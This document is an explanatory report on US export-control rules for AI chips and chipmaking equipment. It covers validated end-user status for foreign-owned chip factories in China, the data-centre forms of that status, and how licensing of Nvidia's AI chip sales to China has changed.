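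The company would have had a reasonable argument. Other Indian buyers could get H100s without a licence in practice, so the condition put the company at a disadvantage for no obvious benefit. BIS described the November 2026 rule as formalizing a rescission it had announced in May 2025, which could suggest that the important decision came with the announcement.

The wording supports the opposite answer. The regulations still required a licence, and BIS had said only that it would not punish exporters who shipped without one. When it adopted paragraph (h), BIS explained that conditions would stop applying "when the EAR are amended". The FAQs likewise refer to the publication of a rule. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the May 2025 press release announced a planned rescission, which implies that the rescission had not yet happened.

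In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules, and GAO took up the question. The Act can cover statements that never become part of an agency's regulations, so even if the press release counted as a rule, that would not mean BIS had amended the EAR.

The reporting condition would probably have continued until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed the requirement from the regulations. If the company had stopped reporting in May 2025, it would have broken its condition for about 18 months, and paragraph (h) preserves liability for violations before a licence requirement ended. BIS would have found it awkward to punish the company while letting everyone else ship without a licence. But Pillsbury says companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance during this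 period, and sending four reports a year would have been an easy way to avoid the risk.

### If BIS lifts a requirement and later restores it

Suppose BIS removes the licence requirement for a type of sensor in 2028 and restores it in 2029. A Chinese validated end-user received 100 of these sensors in 2027, on condition that it kept them at one site. The condition ends in 2028, but paragraph (h) does not specify whether it applies again in 2029.

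One could argue that the condition applies again, because paragraph (h) releases the company "if the items no longer require a license", and in 2029 they require one again. The company's authorization may also still contain the original condition, and the concern that led BIS to impose it may have returned.

The stronger argument is that the condition has ended permanently. BIS headed paragraph (h) "Termination of Conditions", rather than suspension, and the paragraph distinguishes violations committed before a licence requirement was removed from conduct afterwards. The company may also have lawfully moved the sensors to another site during 2028, and reviving the condition would then put it in breach because of that move.

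If the company wanted to send the old sensors to another country or transfer them to another Chinese firm, it would have to follow the rules in force at the time. Under the restored requirement, it might need a licence even though the original condition no longer applied.

New deliveries would make the inventory harder to manage. Suppose the company bought another 100 sensors without a licence in 2028 and received 100 more under its status in 2029. Only the last 100 would clearly carry the condition, but all 300 might be in the same bin. Under the method BIS accepted in 2012, the company could keep all 300 at one site. It is less certain that the company could move any 200 elsewhere and rely on its accounts to show that the remaining 100 were the restricted ones.

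A temporary suspension raises a further difficulty because the requirement may return. In November 2025, BIS suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies for a year, then extended the suspension by two months on the day it was due to end. Both steps were formal rules with an end date, unlike the May 2025 press release on the AI Diffusion Rule.

The affiliates rule concerns buyers, so its suspension would not normally trigger paragraph (h). But BIS could suspend a licence requirement for an item in the same way. The item would then not need a licence, and the conditions on it would appear to end. If the conditions could not return afterwards, a two-month suspension would permanently remove them from every such item that validated end-users already had in that country.

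BIS would probably not want a short suspension to end existing conditions, and it could prevent this by stating in the suspension that they remain in force. Without that statement, a validated end-user would have a good argument that its conditions had ended, but would be wise to ask BIS before acting on it.

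## How did foreign-owned chip factories in China gain and lose the status?

Four foreign-owned chip factories in China came to rely on validated end-user status after October 2022. Two of them could receive almost anything subject to the EAR that they needed for their type of memory, a much broader permission than any other company on BIS's list had. BIS withdrew the status from all four at the end of 2025 and now approves supplies one year at a time.

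| Factory | Owner | What it makes | Validated end-user status before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND, memory that keeps data without power | Nearly everything needed to make NAND |
| Wuxi | SK hynix | DRAM, a computer's fast working memory | Nearly everything needed to make DRAM |
| Dalian | Intel, then SK hynix | NAND | Particular items, listed by ECCN |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Logic chips, which process data | Never published |

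### Why did the October 2022 controls threaten these factories?

The rule that created the ECCNs for AI chips also restricted supplies to advanced chip factories in China. An exporter needed a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knew that the item was for developing or producing chips at such a factory. A factory counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer
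- DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating features) of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

"Any item" included EAR99 goods that could otherwise go to China freely. Chip factories constantly need spare parts, chemicals and software updates, so the rule could have stopped production even at a factory that was buying no new machines.

A second restriction applied to US persons. The National Law Review's *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export* explains that they needed a licence to support advanced factories even with items outside the EAR, for example by servicing a foreign-made machine. Within days, companies asked Americans working in Chinese chip factories to leave, according to *Just the Facts*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. It was unclear whether the rule required all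 of them to leave.

BIS set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories and case-by-case review for those owned by multinationals. Samsung and SK hynix therefore had a real chance of getting licences, but could not count on getting them in time to keep production running.

Validated end-user status did not exempt the factories that already had it from the new factory rule. BIS had approved SK hynix in 2010, and Samsung and Intel in 2013, to receive particular kinds of equipment and materials without a licence. But section 748.15 of the EAR bars validated end-users in China from using those items for activities that part 744 restricts, and BIS had put the new rule in part 744. A machine that Samsung could previously receive without a licence now needed one if Samsung would use it to make 128-layer NAND.

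BIS first dealt with this by issuing one-year waivers, which it did not publish. Samsung and SK hynix received theirs in October 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix*. TSMC also received one for its Nanjing factory. ArentFox Schiff called the waivers "mysterious" and wondered whether smaller companies would get the same treatment.

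### What could Samsung and SK hynix receive from October 2023?

A year later, BIS made the arrangement for the two South Korean companies permanent with *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023). The change took effect on 17 October, the day BIS released its tougher rules on AI chips. BIS said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies.

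The new entry for Samsung's Xi'an factory covered "all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations" necessary for developing or producing NAND. SK hynix's entry for Wuxi covered the same for DRAM. Both excluded extreme ultraviolet (EUV) equipment and the parts, components, software and technology specially designed for it.

EUV machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest features on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The exclusion had little effect on Samsung, because manufacturers increase NAND capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which does not require EUV. It affected SK hynix more, because the company uses EUV for its newest DRAM. South Korean press reported in early 2024 that SK hynix planned to send partly finished wafers from Wuxi to South Korea for the EUV step and then bring them back.

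A missing word in SK hynix's entry caused some uncertainty about which parts the company could receive. Samsung's entry excluded EUV equipment and specially designed parts "therefor", meaning parts for EUV equipment. BIS left "therefor" out of SK hynix's entry, so a very literal reader could have concluded that SK hynix could not receive specially designed parts for any machine. By February 2025, both entries on BIS's list included the word.

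The entries also exempted the two factories from specific end-use restrictions:

| Provision | What it restricts | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Section 744.23(a)(1)(iii) and (a)(2)(iii) | Sending any item subject to the EAR for use in making chips at an advanced factory in China | Suppliers could ship items for advanced memory without a licence |
| Section 744.6(c)(2)(i) to (iii) | Support by US persons for advanced chipmaking in China, using items outside the EAR | American engineers could help the factory without a licence |

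BIS had to add these exemptions because Samsung could otherwise have received a machine under its new entry but been barred from using it to make the memory the entry was for. BIS changed section 748.15(d) at the same time to allow for the exemptions.

The rest of part 744 and the usual duties of a validated end-user in China still applied. For example, Samsung could not use its equipment to help build a Chinese supercomputer.

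The entries were broad enough that they may have covered AI chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Items Eligible for VEU Program*, a law firm's summary, they also covered items that BIS newly controlled in its advanced computing rules that month. If Samsung had needed a server with restricted AI chips to find defects on its NAND wafers, its entry would seem to have allowed it. A server for training a chatbot would not have qualified, because it was not necessary for making NAND. There is no public evidence that either company received AI chips in this way.

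### How did Intel's and TSMC's permissions differ?

Intel's entry for Dalian was much narrower. It listed ECCNs for chipmaking equipment, light-sensitive coatings, chemical-handling equipment and some technology, and named the factory and a nearby logistics warehouse as the approved sites. The entry did not include the exemptions from part 744 that Samsung and SK hynix had. Dalian would have needed another authorization to use American equipment for NAND with 128 or more layers.

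The name on the entry was also out of date. In 2020, SK hynix agreed to buy Intel's NAND business, including the factory, for $9 billion. It took control of the site before the October 2022 rule, but the sale didn't close until March 2025. SK hynix runs part of the business through Solidigm, a subsidiary based in California.

TSMC announced in May 2024 that its Nanjing factory had received validated end-user status, which replaced its temporary permission. BIS never added the factory to the public list. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* says the authorization reportedly covered key chipmaking equipment and technology for a factory that makes 16-nanometre and older types of chip.

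The EAR listed Samsung's address and eligible items but not what TSMC's Nanjing factory could receive, which was unusual for a programme built around a public list. A supplier would have had to rely on TSMC or BIS for that information, and outsiders could not tell whether TSMC's terms were as generous as Samsung's.

### Why did BIS remove three Chinese companies in December 2024?

While the South Korean factories had broad permissions, BIS was removing Chinese-owned companies from the validated end-user list. Its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) removed three on 2 December 2024: Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, which makes machines for etching chips, and the chipmakers CSMC Technologies and Shanghai Huahong Grace.

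Huahong Grace succeeded Hua Hong NEC, one of the two companies whose approval the Wisconsin Project had criticized in 2008. It had therefore kept the status for almost 17 years after that warning.

BIS described the rule as part of a larger effort to control advanced computing and chipmaking items. The same rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List. BIS said they were involved in making advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or had supported China's military-civil fusion strategy. The three former validated end-users were not among the 140, so what BIS said about those organisations should not be read as an accusation against all three.

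Most of the newly listed companies needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. The three that lost their validated status lost an advantage but faced no new restriction from BIS. They needed licences only for items that already required one because of where the companies were or how they would use the items.

### The revocation of 2025

BIS announced on 29 August 2025 that Samsung, SK hynix and Intel's former Dalian factory would lose their status too. It published the rule on 2 September and gave them 120 days, until 31 December, to get licences. TSMC said the US government had told it that its Nanjing factory would lose its authorization on the same date.

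In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the programme a "Biden-era loophole" that let a few foreign companies import most American chipmaking goods without licences. It said no US-owned factory had the same privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, said such loopholes put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

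That description is fair for the 2023 entries but misleading for the programme as a whole. The Bush administration created validated end-user status in 2007. All five companies still on the list are subsidiaries of American companies or joint ventures with American partners. Any American chipmaker with a factory in China could have applied.

The claim about competition also has a weakness. Micron, the main American rival to Samsung and SK hynix in memory, tests and packages chips in China but does not make wafers there, so it would have had little use for permission to equip an advanced wafer factory. Micron could still benefit indirectly if its rivals' Chinese factories became less efficient.

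BIS had a better argument, based on security, that it did not make in the announcement. The 2023 entries had no expiry date and no published limit on quantities. They did not stop the companies from installing newer machines every year, except for EUV machines, even though the US government was trying to hold back advanced chipmaking in China. Foreign ownership reduces the risk that the equipment will help China's own chipmakers, but the machines and many of the engineers who run them are still in China.

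BIS estimated that removing the three factories would lead to 1,000 extra licence applications a year, which would take 495 hours of paperwork. That is about half an hour per application, which covers filling in the form but not negotiating with officials or waiting for a decision. ArentFox Schiff notes that the estimate also left out TSMC.

The revocation removed the authorization that had made individual licences unnecessary. It did not create or widen any licence requirement, since the 2022 restrictions already covered these factories. Any conditions BIS had attached to specific equipment already in the factories probably still applied, because the revocation did not relax the controls on that equipment.

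Lam Research Service, a subsidiary of an American equipment maker, still has an approved office at the Dalian factory's address, and BIS left its entry unchanged. That entry is unlikely to provide a way round the revocation, because it has no exemption from part 744 either.

### How did the companies and governments respond?

SK hynix said it would stay in close contact with the South Korean and US governments and try to limit the effect on its business. Samsung did not comment publicly. South Korea's industry ministry said it had stressed to the Commerce Department that the factories' stable operation was important to global chip supplies, and would keep negotiating. Neither the companies nor the governments threatened retaliation.

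TSMC said it was talking to the US government and remained committed to running its Nanjing factory without interruption. Taiwan's economics ministry said the revocation could make the factory's operations less predictable but would not damage the competitiveness of Taiwan's chip industry. The ministry put the factory's share of TSMC's total capacity at about 3%.

The tone differed because South Korea had far more production to protect. Press estimates have put the share made in China at roughly 40% for both Samsung's NAND and SK hynix's DRAM.

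### What replaced the status?

At the end of December 2025, the US government granted Samsung and SK hynix annual licences for 2026. TSMC announced its own licence on 1 January. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) explains that the licences let suppliers ship certain equipment and technology up to set quantities.

| | Samsung's and SK hynix's status from 2023 | Annual licences for 2026 |
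|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until BIS withdrew it | One year |
| Items | Everything needed for the factory's type of memory, except EUV | Certain equipment and technology |
| Quantity | No limit in the published entry | Limited |
| Expansion and upgrades | Allowed by the published entry, except with EUV | BIS does not intend to allow them |
| Terms | Published in the EAR, apart from any individual conditions | Not published |

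The annual licences keep one of the main benefits of the old status. TSMC said its suppliers would not need individual licences to ship to Nanjing. If Samsung's and SK hynix's licences work the same way, BIS has probably received far fewer than the 1,000 extra applications it predicted.

But the companies have to forecast their needs a year ahead. Suppose SK hynix gets approval for 50 replacement pumps and a fault destroys 60. Under SK hynix's old validated end-user status, a supplier could have sent all 60 immediately. Now the supplier might have to ask BIS for permission to send the last ten while part of the production line stands idle. The companies also have to renegotiate every year with a government that wants them to invest in the United States.

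### What has been decided for 2027?

As of 9 December 2026, BIS had not yet issued the 2027 approvals for Samsung and SK hynix, according to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026) on the South Korean news site iNews24. BIS may still grant them, since it granted the 2026 licences only days before they were needed.

SK hynix has separately asked for licences to expand in Dalian, where it wants to fill empty factory space with American equipment and make more advanced NAND. It argued that the extra revenue would help Solidigm build two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion. AsiaOne reported that by early November Solidigm had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August and had drafted several versions of its applications. The Treasury Department would also have had to waive its restrictions on American investment in China, and was waiting for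 Commerce to decide first.

Kessler held to the policy he had announced in 2025, although the department did not formally refuse the application. On 4 December 2026, Solidigm dropped the New York plan, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The department had still not granted the licences for Dalian. One of Reuters' sources said that a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed to the decision, so the licensing delay was probably not the only cause. Still, the case suggests that the ban on expansion is more than an opening position in negotiations, because the administration kept to it when a very large investment in the United States was at stake.

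Congress may add further controls. On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee published a defence bill that includes the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China as tightly as the United States does. The bill exempts existing factories owned and run by companies from outside China and other countries of concern. That would spare Samsung and SK hynix the new restrictions, but they would still need BIS's annual approval.

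### Why do memory factories matter to AI chips?

An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK hynix and Samsung make in South Korea, not at their Chinese factories. The EUV exclusion helped keep their HBM production in South Korea, because SK hynix uses EUV to make the DRAM in its newest HBM. The company's 2023 validated end-user entry did not clearly rule out making HBM in Wuxi, since HBM is a kind of DRAM.

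The Chinese factories affect the supply of HBM indirectly. SK hynix's Wuxi factory makes ordinary DRAM, which AI servers also need in large amounts. If its output fell, SK hynix would have to sell less ordinary DRAM or make it on South Korean lines that could otherwise make HBM. NAND from Xi'an and Dalian goes into solid-state drives, which data centres use to store training data and copies of AI models.

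BIS was therefore trying to keep these factories supplying the world without letting them strengthen China's AI industry. When it removed the three Chinese companies in its December 2024 package, it also imposed new licence requirements on HBM, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. SK hynix could keep receiving equipment for making DRAM in Wuxi, but needed a licence to sell HBM to a Chinese AI chip designer.

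The ban on upgrades makes this balance harder to maintain. Memory makers cut costs by fitting more data onto each wafer, which usually takes new equipment. A former senior Commerce Department official warned that one-year licences could gradually leave the South Korean-owned factories making older types of memory, according to *前 美상무부 관리 "삼성·SK 中공장, 1년 허가에 구형 공장 전락 우려"* (2026), an article in the South Korean business newspaper 이데일리. The article also raised the question of whether the restrictions serve American and South Korean interests during a worldwide memory shortage.

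The shortage is now a weaker argument for NAND than for DRAM. According to Reuters, the research firm TrendForce found that NAND prices fell across all product lines in November 2026 and forecast that supply would exceed demand in 2027. Competition is a more lasting concern, because if the Xi'an and Dalian factories can't keep cutting costs, some of their customers may switch to Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese NAND maker that has been on the Entity List since 2022.

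## Could a data centre become a validated end-user for AI chips?

In October 2024, BIS created a form of validated end-user status for data centres that wanted AI chips. China was never eligible, India had no practical use for it, and BIS's public list still included no data centres in May 2026.

BIS set out the new form, Data Center VEU, in a rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. An approved operator could receive AI chips without individual licences, along with any other listed goods that were necessary for a data centre and would otherwise need a licence for its country. One approval could therefore cover the chips, the servers and the network equipment connecting them. BIS excluded goods controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons, as it did under General VEU, the original form for companies in China and India. It also excluded "600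 series" items, which are mostly military goods.

BIS expected only about ten applications, so it presumably had a few large operators in mind.

### Could China or India use it?

Both forms of the status are in the same section of the EAR. Export Compliance Daily (2024) distinguished between them, reporting that the "general" authorizations covered companies in China and India and that the new form had more barriers to entry. Some trade reports probably confused the two when they said the rule would let Nvidia supply data centres in China and India.

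A country was eligible for Data Center VEU only if exporting AI chips there required a licence and the country was not in Country Group D:5. China was ineligible because it is in D:5. India is not in D:5, but it was also ineligible because exporting AI chips there did not require a licence in October 2024. The United Arab Emirates was eligible because it was in D:4, where AI chip exports required a licence, but not in D:5.

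Some sales to India did need a licence at the time, such as those to Chinese-owned companies. But that requirement depended on who the buyer was, whereas the rule referred to destinations. It would also have been strange to open the programme to India only because Chinese-owned data centres there faced restrictions.

The wording left a gap for Macau, which is outside D:5 even though BIS treats it much like China in the chip rules. The approval committee could have refused any application from there, and BIS closed the gap in January 2025.

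India became eligible that month, when the AI Diffusion Rule introduced its worldwide licence requirement.

| Period | Was India eligible? | Would the status have helped most Indian companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 to 12 January 2025 | No | No, because they could buy AI chips without a licence |
| 13 January 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Yes | Only if BIS had enforced the worldwide requirement |
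| Since 19 November 2026 | Probably not | No, because they can buy AI chips without a licence |

### What did applicants have to show in October 2024?

BIS asked for everything it wanted from a General VEU applicant, plus a detailed account of how the data centre would run. This included:

- physical security at each site, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in
- plans for cybersecurity, staff vetting and responding to incidents
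- the design of the network and the companies providing services to it
- how much computing power each type of use would need
- current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the applicant from naming them
- business links with armed forces, governments and organisations on the Entity List.

The customer list mattered because a cloud company could keep all its chips in its own building and still let a Chinese military contractor use them over the internet.

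Applicants also had to explain how they would keep Chinese-made equipment out of the data centre and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. Taken literally, the requirement was very hard to meet, because a data centre contains thousands of cables, fans and power supplies, many of them made in China. But BIS's introduction to the rule mentioned only "prohibited" technology and vendors. In January 2025, BIS limited the requirement mainly to advanced chips and network equipment from Chinese companies, and to equipment that the US telecommunications regulator had listed as a security risk.

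To complete the process, a company needed its government to approach the Commerce and State departments and assure them that the technology would be safe and secure. This gave Washington some influence over the host government as well as the company, but it also meant that a company could lose its chance because of an unrelated diplomatic dispute.

### What happened after approval?

BIS said it would send the data centre's operator a letter listing the items it could receive and any conditions. It is less clear where BIS recorded the conditions for the companies in China and India.

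Its examples included keeping out anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List, accepting inspections, and not supplying computing power above set limits to "entities or countries of concern". Two years later, BIS imposed a similar limit on data centres worldwide through its control on remote access.

Some of these conditions might have continued even if the chips had stopped needing a licence, because paragraph (h) of section 748.15 ends only conditions "associated with the items". That phrase covers a limit on who may use a chip, but it might not cover a duty to guard the whole building.

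The operator had to report to BIS every January and July. The BIS text from late 2024 required it to describe its inventory, when the goods arrived and who received them, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer was doing with its share.

A data centre with validated end-user (VEU) status could use the chips only at its own facilities. Within the country, it could move them only to another of its approved sites, and it needed separate authorization to send them abroad. These limits were tighter than those for General VEU, which also lets a company use goods at a site it effectively controls and receive goods from suppliers in the same country.

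### How did the universal and national forms differ?

The AI Diffusion Rule replaced this single form with two in January 2025.

| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company or its ultimate parent could be based | The United States or one of 18 first-tier partners | Most countries, but not Macau or D:5 countries |
| What one authorization covered | Data centres anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries | Data centres in one country |
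| Limit on computing power | Shares of the company's own total | A fixed allowance for each company in each country |
| Requirements for approval | Only the published guidelines | The guidelines, plus any others BIS chose for that location |
| Customer list | Not required | Required |

A universal holder could place up to 25% of its AI computing power outside the first-tier countries, but no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. A holder based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there.

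Suppose an American cloud company owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s. It would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could have put up to 500,000 (25%) outside the first-tier countries, with no more than 140,000 of those in India. To place all 500,000 there, it would have needed sites in at least four such countries. Once it had reached its limit in India, it could have added 7,000 H100s there only by increasing its total by 100,000.

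These shares reflected two of BIS's aims. It said American AI developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, but it wanted the most advanced models trained in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse.

The owner of the chips applied for the status, and if another company operated them, that company needed an authorization too. BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days. A company that held the status had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

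### How many chips could an Indian data centre have had?

A national holder's allowance increased over time. The table converts it into H100s, using the H100's TPP of 15,832.

| Period | Allowance per company in each country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
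| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure caps the total number of chips installed, not new deliveries that quarter. Chips that failed or were sold did not count, so the company could replace them. The first row would have had no effect, because exporters did not have to comply with the rule until May 2025.

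Suppose an Indian cloud company had obtained national status and wanted to install 150,000 H100s near Mumbai in early 2026. Their combined performance would have been:

150,000 × 15,832 = 2,374,800,000 TPP

This was above the allowance for the first quarter of 2026 but below the one for the second. The company could have installed about 119,900 chips by the end of March and the other 30,100 from April.

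Without the status, the company would have had to compete for licences under India's national limit of about 49,900 H100s for 2025 to 2027, and its project was three times that size. Chips held by a company with national status did not count towards the country's limit, and by 2027 that company's own allowance would have been more than six times the limit. For an Indian company that wanted a very large cluster, national status would have mattered much more than the country limit, which attracted most of the attention.

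All the company's data centres in India would have shared one allowance. To build in Indonesia as well, it would have needed a second authorization, with a separate allowance.

The national form could even allow more chips in a single country than the universal one. An American company would have needed about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide before its 7% share matched the 320,000 that a national holder could have had in India in 2027.

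### What could the operator use the chips for?

The Indian company could have had enough chips to train a leading AI model, but it would have needed BIS's permission to train one. The guidelines in BIS's Supplement No. 10 to part 748 barred validated end-users from training the most advanced closed-weight models outside first-tier countries without authorization. The developer of a closed-weight model does not release its weights, which are the numbers the model learns during training.

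The guidelines also restricted where holders could store those weights. A data centre outside the first-tier countries needed an owner or operator based in one of them. An American company could have run its best model from its own data centre in Mumbai, but could not have stored the weights in one that an Indian company wholly owned and ran. The Indian company could still have run open-weight models and less advanced closed ones.

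Holders were allowed to fine-tune an advanced model (train it further for a particular purpose) if this took no more than 25% of the computing operations used to train the original. In India, that would mainly have helped American-owned data centres, since they could store the weights.

The security standards barred windows in server rooms and required each site to have either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest level for unclassified cloud services. The operator needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and had to report thefts in transit within 30 days.

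People who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country could not enter the data centre unescorted. Those who had worked for companies based in a D:5 country needed extra vetting.

Operators also had to prevent the theft of advanced model weights over the network. If an interface sent out data fast enough for someone to copy the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions. For one terabyte of weights, the threshold works out at about 63 kilobytes a second.

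National applicants had to explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel to and from nearby secure servers. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the machine answering is close by. The operator would also have needed to identify the individual chips, because a quick reply does not prove that every chip is still there.

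### The case for approving data centres in advance

The main attraction of validated end-user status is speed. A large data centre receives chips in stages, often from several suppliers, and under ordinary licensing each supplier may need its own licence. The status would have removed that need and made it easier for an operator to commit money to a building and power supply before the chips arrived.

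The time saved would have come later, though, because preparing the security plans and obtaining assurances from a government could take much longer than the committee's 30-day review. A company that wanted a single batch of chips might have been better off applying for a licence.

The security argument is stronger. A licence covers particular shipments, while a validated operator has to protect the whole site, vet its staff and keep reporting on what it has. BIS also argued that foreign companies might find valuable uses for AI that American firms would miss, but would need large quantities of chips to do so. Strict security conditions would let BIS allow those quantities at a lower risk than unconditional sales.

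### The case against

BIS conceded in the AI Diffusion Rule that some risk of theft or diversion remains even with a validated buyer in a US-allied country that has strong export controls. Advance approval also makes a mistake more serious. Officials who misjudge a buyer under ordinary licensing may notice before the next order, whereas a validated operator could receive tens of thousands of chips before officials looked at it closely again.

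The October 2024 rule contained no limit on quantities, although BIS could have put one in the approval letter. The January 2025 rule set limits but accepted a "credible plan" for security in place of a proven record. New companies with little history for officials to check could therefore have qualified, although they are the buyers least suited to advance approval.

Inspection had been a weakness of General VEU in China. Data Center VEU partly addressed this by requiring the host government to give assurances first and the operator to agree to visits. But an inspector counting chips could not see what customers had done with them the previous month, so BIS would have depended mostly on the operator's own logs and reports for that information.

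In January 2025, BIS stopped requiring operators to report how they were using their computing power, and only national holders still had to list their customers. In return, holders had to account for their chips facility by facility every February and August, in addition to the reports due in January and July. The changes would have made it easier to notice missing chips but harder to notice a suspicious customer.

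BIS could have withdrawn the status from an operator that broke the rules, but the operator would still have had the chips already delivered. Losing future deliveries is a much more serious threat to a company that plans to keep expanding than to one that already has all the chips it needs. Advance approval therefore makes most sense for large, established operators that expect to keep buying American chips for years.

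### Did BIS approve any data centres?

There is no public evidence that any data centre received validated end-user (VEU) status. On 17 May 2026, BIS's list contained only General VEUs, all of them in China or India. An unpublished approval is possible, because the January 2025 rule let operators use their approval letters before BIS had added a new site's address to the list, and BIS never listed TSMC's factory in Nanjing.

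The timing probably explains much of this. The October 2024 form had existed for only three months when BIS replaced it. Four months after that, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and companies in India no longer had a reason to apply. Companies in the United Arab Emirates still needed permission to receive AI chips. But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS had promised a new system without fully explaining it, so preparing a long application under the old one would have been risky.

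### What did the November 2026 rule leave in place?

BIS has probably abolished the universal and national forms of validated end-user status. In November 2026, it rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and "other regulatory changes" made by the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the split into two forms. It also removed the ECCN for model weights, and the guidelines on training and storing advanced models make little sense without it. Some doubt remains because BIS kept a few parts of the rule.

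Data Center VEU probably survives, because BIS created it in a separate rule three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, and the summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention abolishing it. Section 748.15 has most likely returned to roughly its October 2024 wording, with General VEU for China and India and a single form of VEU for data centres elsewhere. If so, operators must again report how they and their customers use the computing power.

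On this reading, the status is now open to data centres in more countries than in 2024, because in November BIS extended the licence requirement to five countries, none of which is in D:5. A Malaysian data-centre company that expects regular deliveries could apply, for example. American-owned data centres in the five countries need the status less, because the new requirement does not cover them if their suppliers meet certain reporting duties. India would become eligible again only if exports of AI chips there again required a licence.

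Approval would not let the Malaysian company rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. The October 2024 wording bars operators from using their chips for any activity that part 744 of the EAR restricts, and that part contains BIS's new remote-access control.

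## How did licences to sell AI chips to China move from refusal to approval?

As far as the public record shows, no Chinese company has received AI chips as a validated end-user, so American companies have had to apply for individual licences. In April 2025 the US government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip with reduced processing speed. By May 2026 it had approved sales of hundreds of thousands of chips that each had more than six times the H20's total processing performance. The licence requirement remained, but the government changed how readily it approved applications and how much it charged.

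| Date | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China | The licence requirement |
| July 2025 | Nvidia said the government had promised to grant H20 licences | Willingness to approve, but no published policy |
| August 2025 | President Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay 15% of their revenue from these sales | The price |
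| December 2025 | Trump said he would allow H200 sales in return for 25% | Willingness to approve, and the price |
| January 2026 | BIS adopted case-by-case review, and Trump imposed a 25% import tariff | The review policy and the price |
| November 2026 | Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China | Nothing in the licensing rules for these chips |

### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS did this without changing its performance thresholds or publishing a rule, because it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it of a risk. The risk in this case was that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

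The requirement also covered other Nvidia chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, the two strengths that BIS's 2023 test did not measure. AMD needed a licence for its comparable MI308. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had already ordered.

In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the reversal to trade talks with China about rare-earth magnets. The licence requirement stayed in place, so the government could withhold licences again if the talks went badly.

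The next month, Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China, and that he had first asked for 20%. The plan raised legal problems because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. The payment would be hard to defend as voluntary, because it decided whether a company got its licence. Nvidia told investors later in August that officials expected at least 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it.

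The plan would have raised little money anyway. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

### What does the January 2026 rule require?

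On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. According to JD Supra, the government would receive a 25% fee in exchange, and the decision also covered AMD's MI325X. The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so companies can use it to train large models as well as run them.

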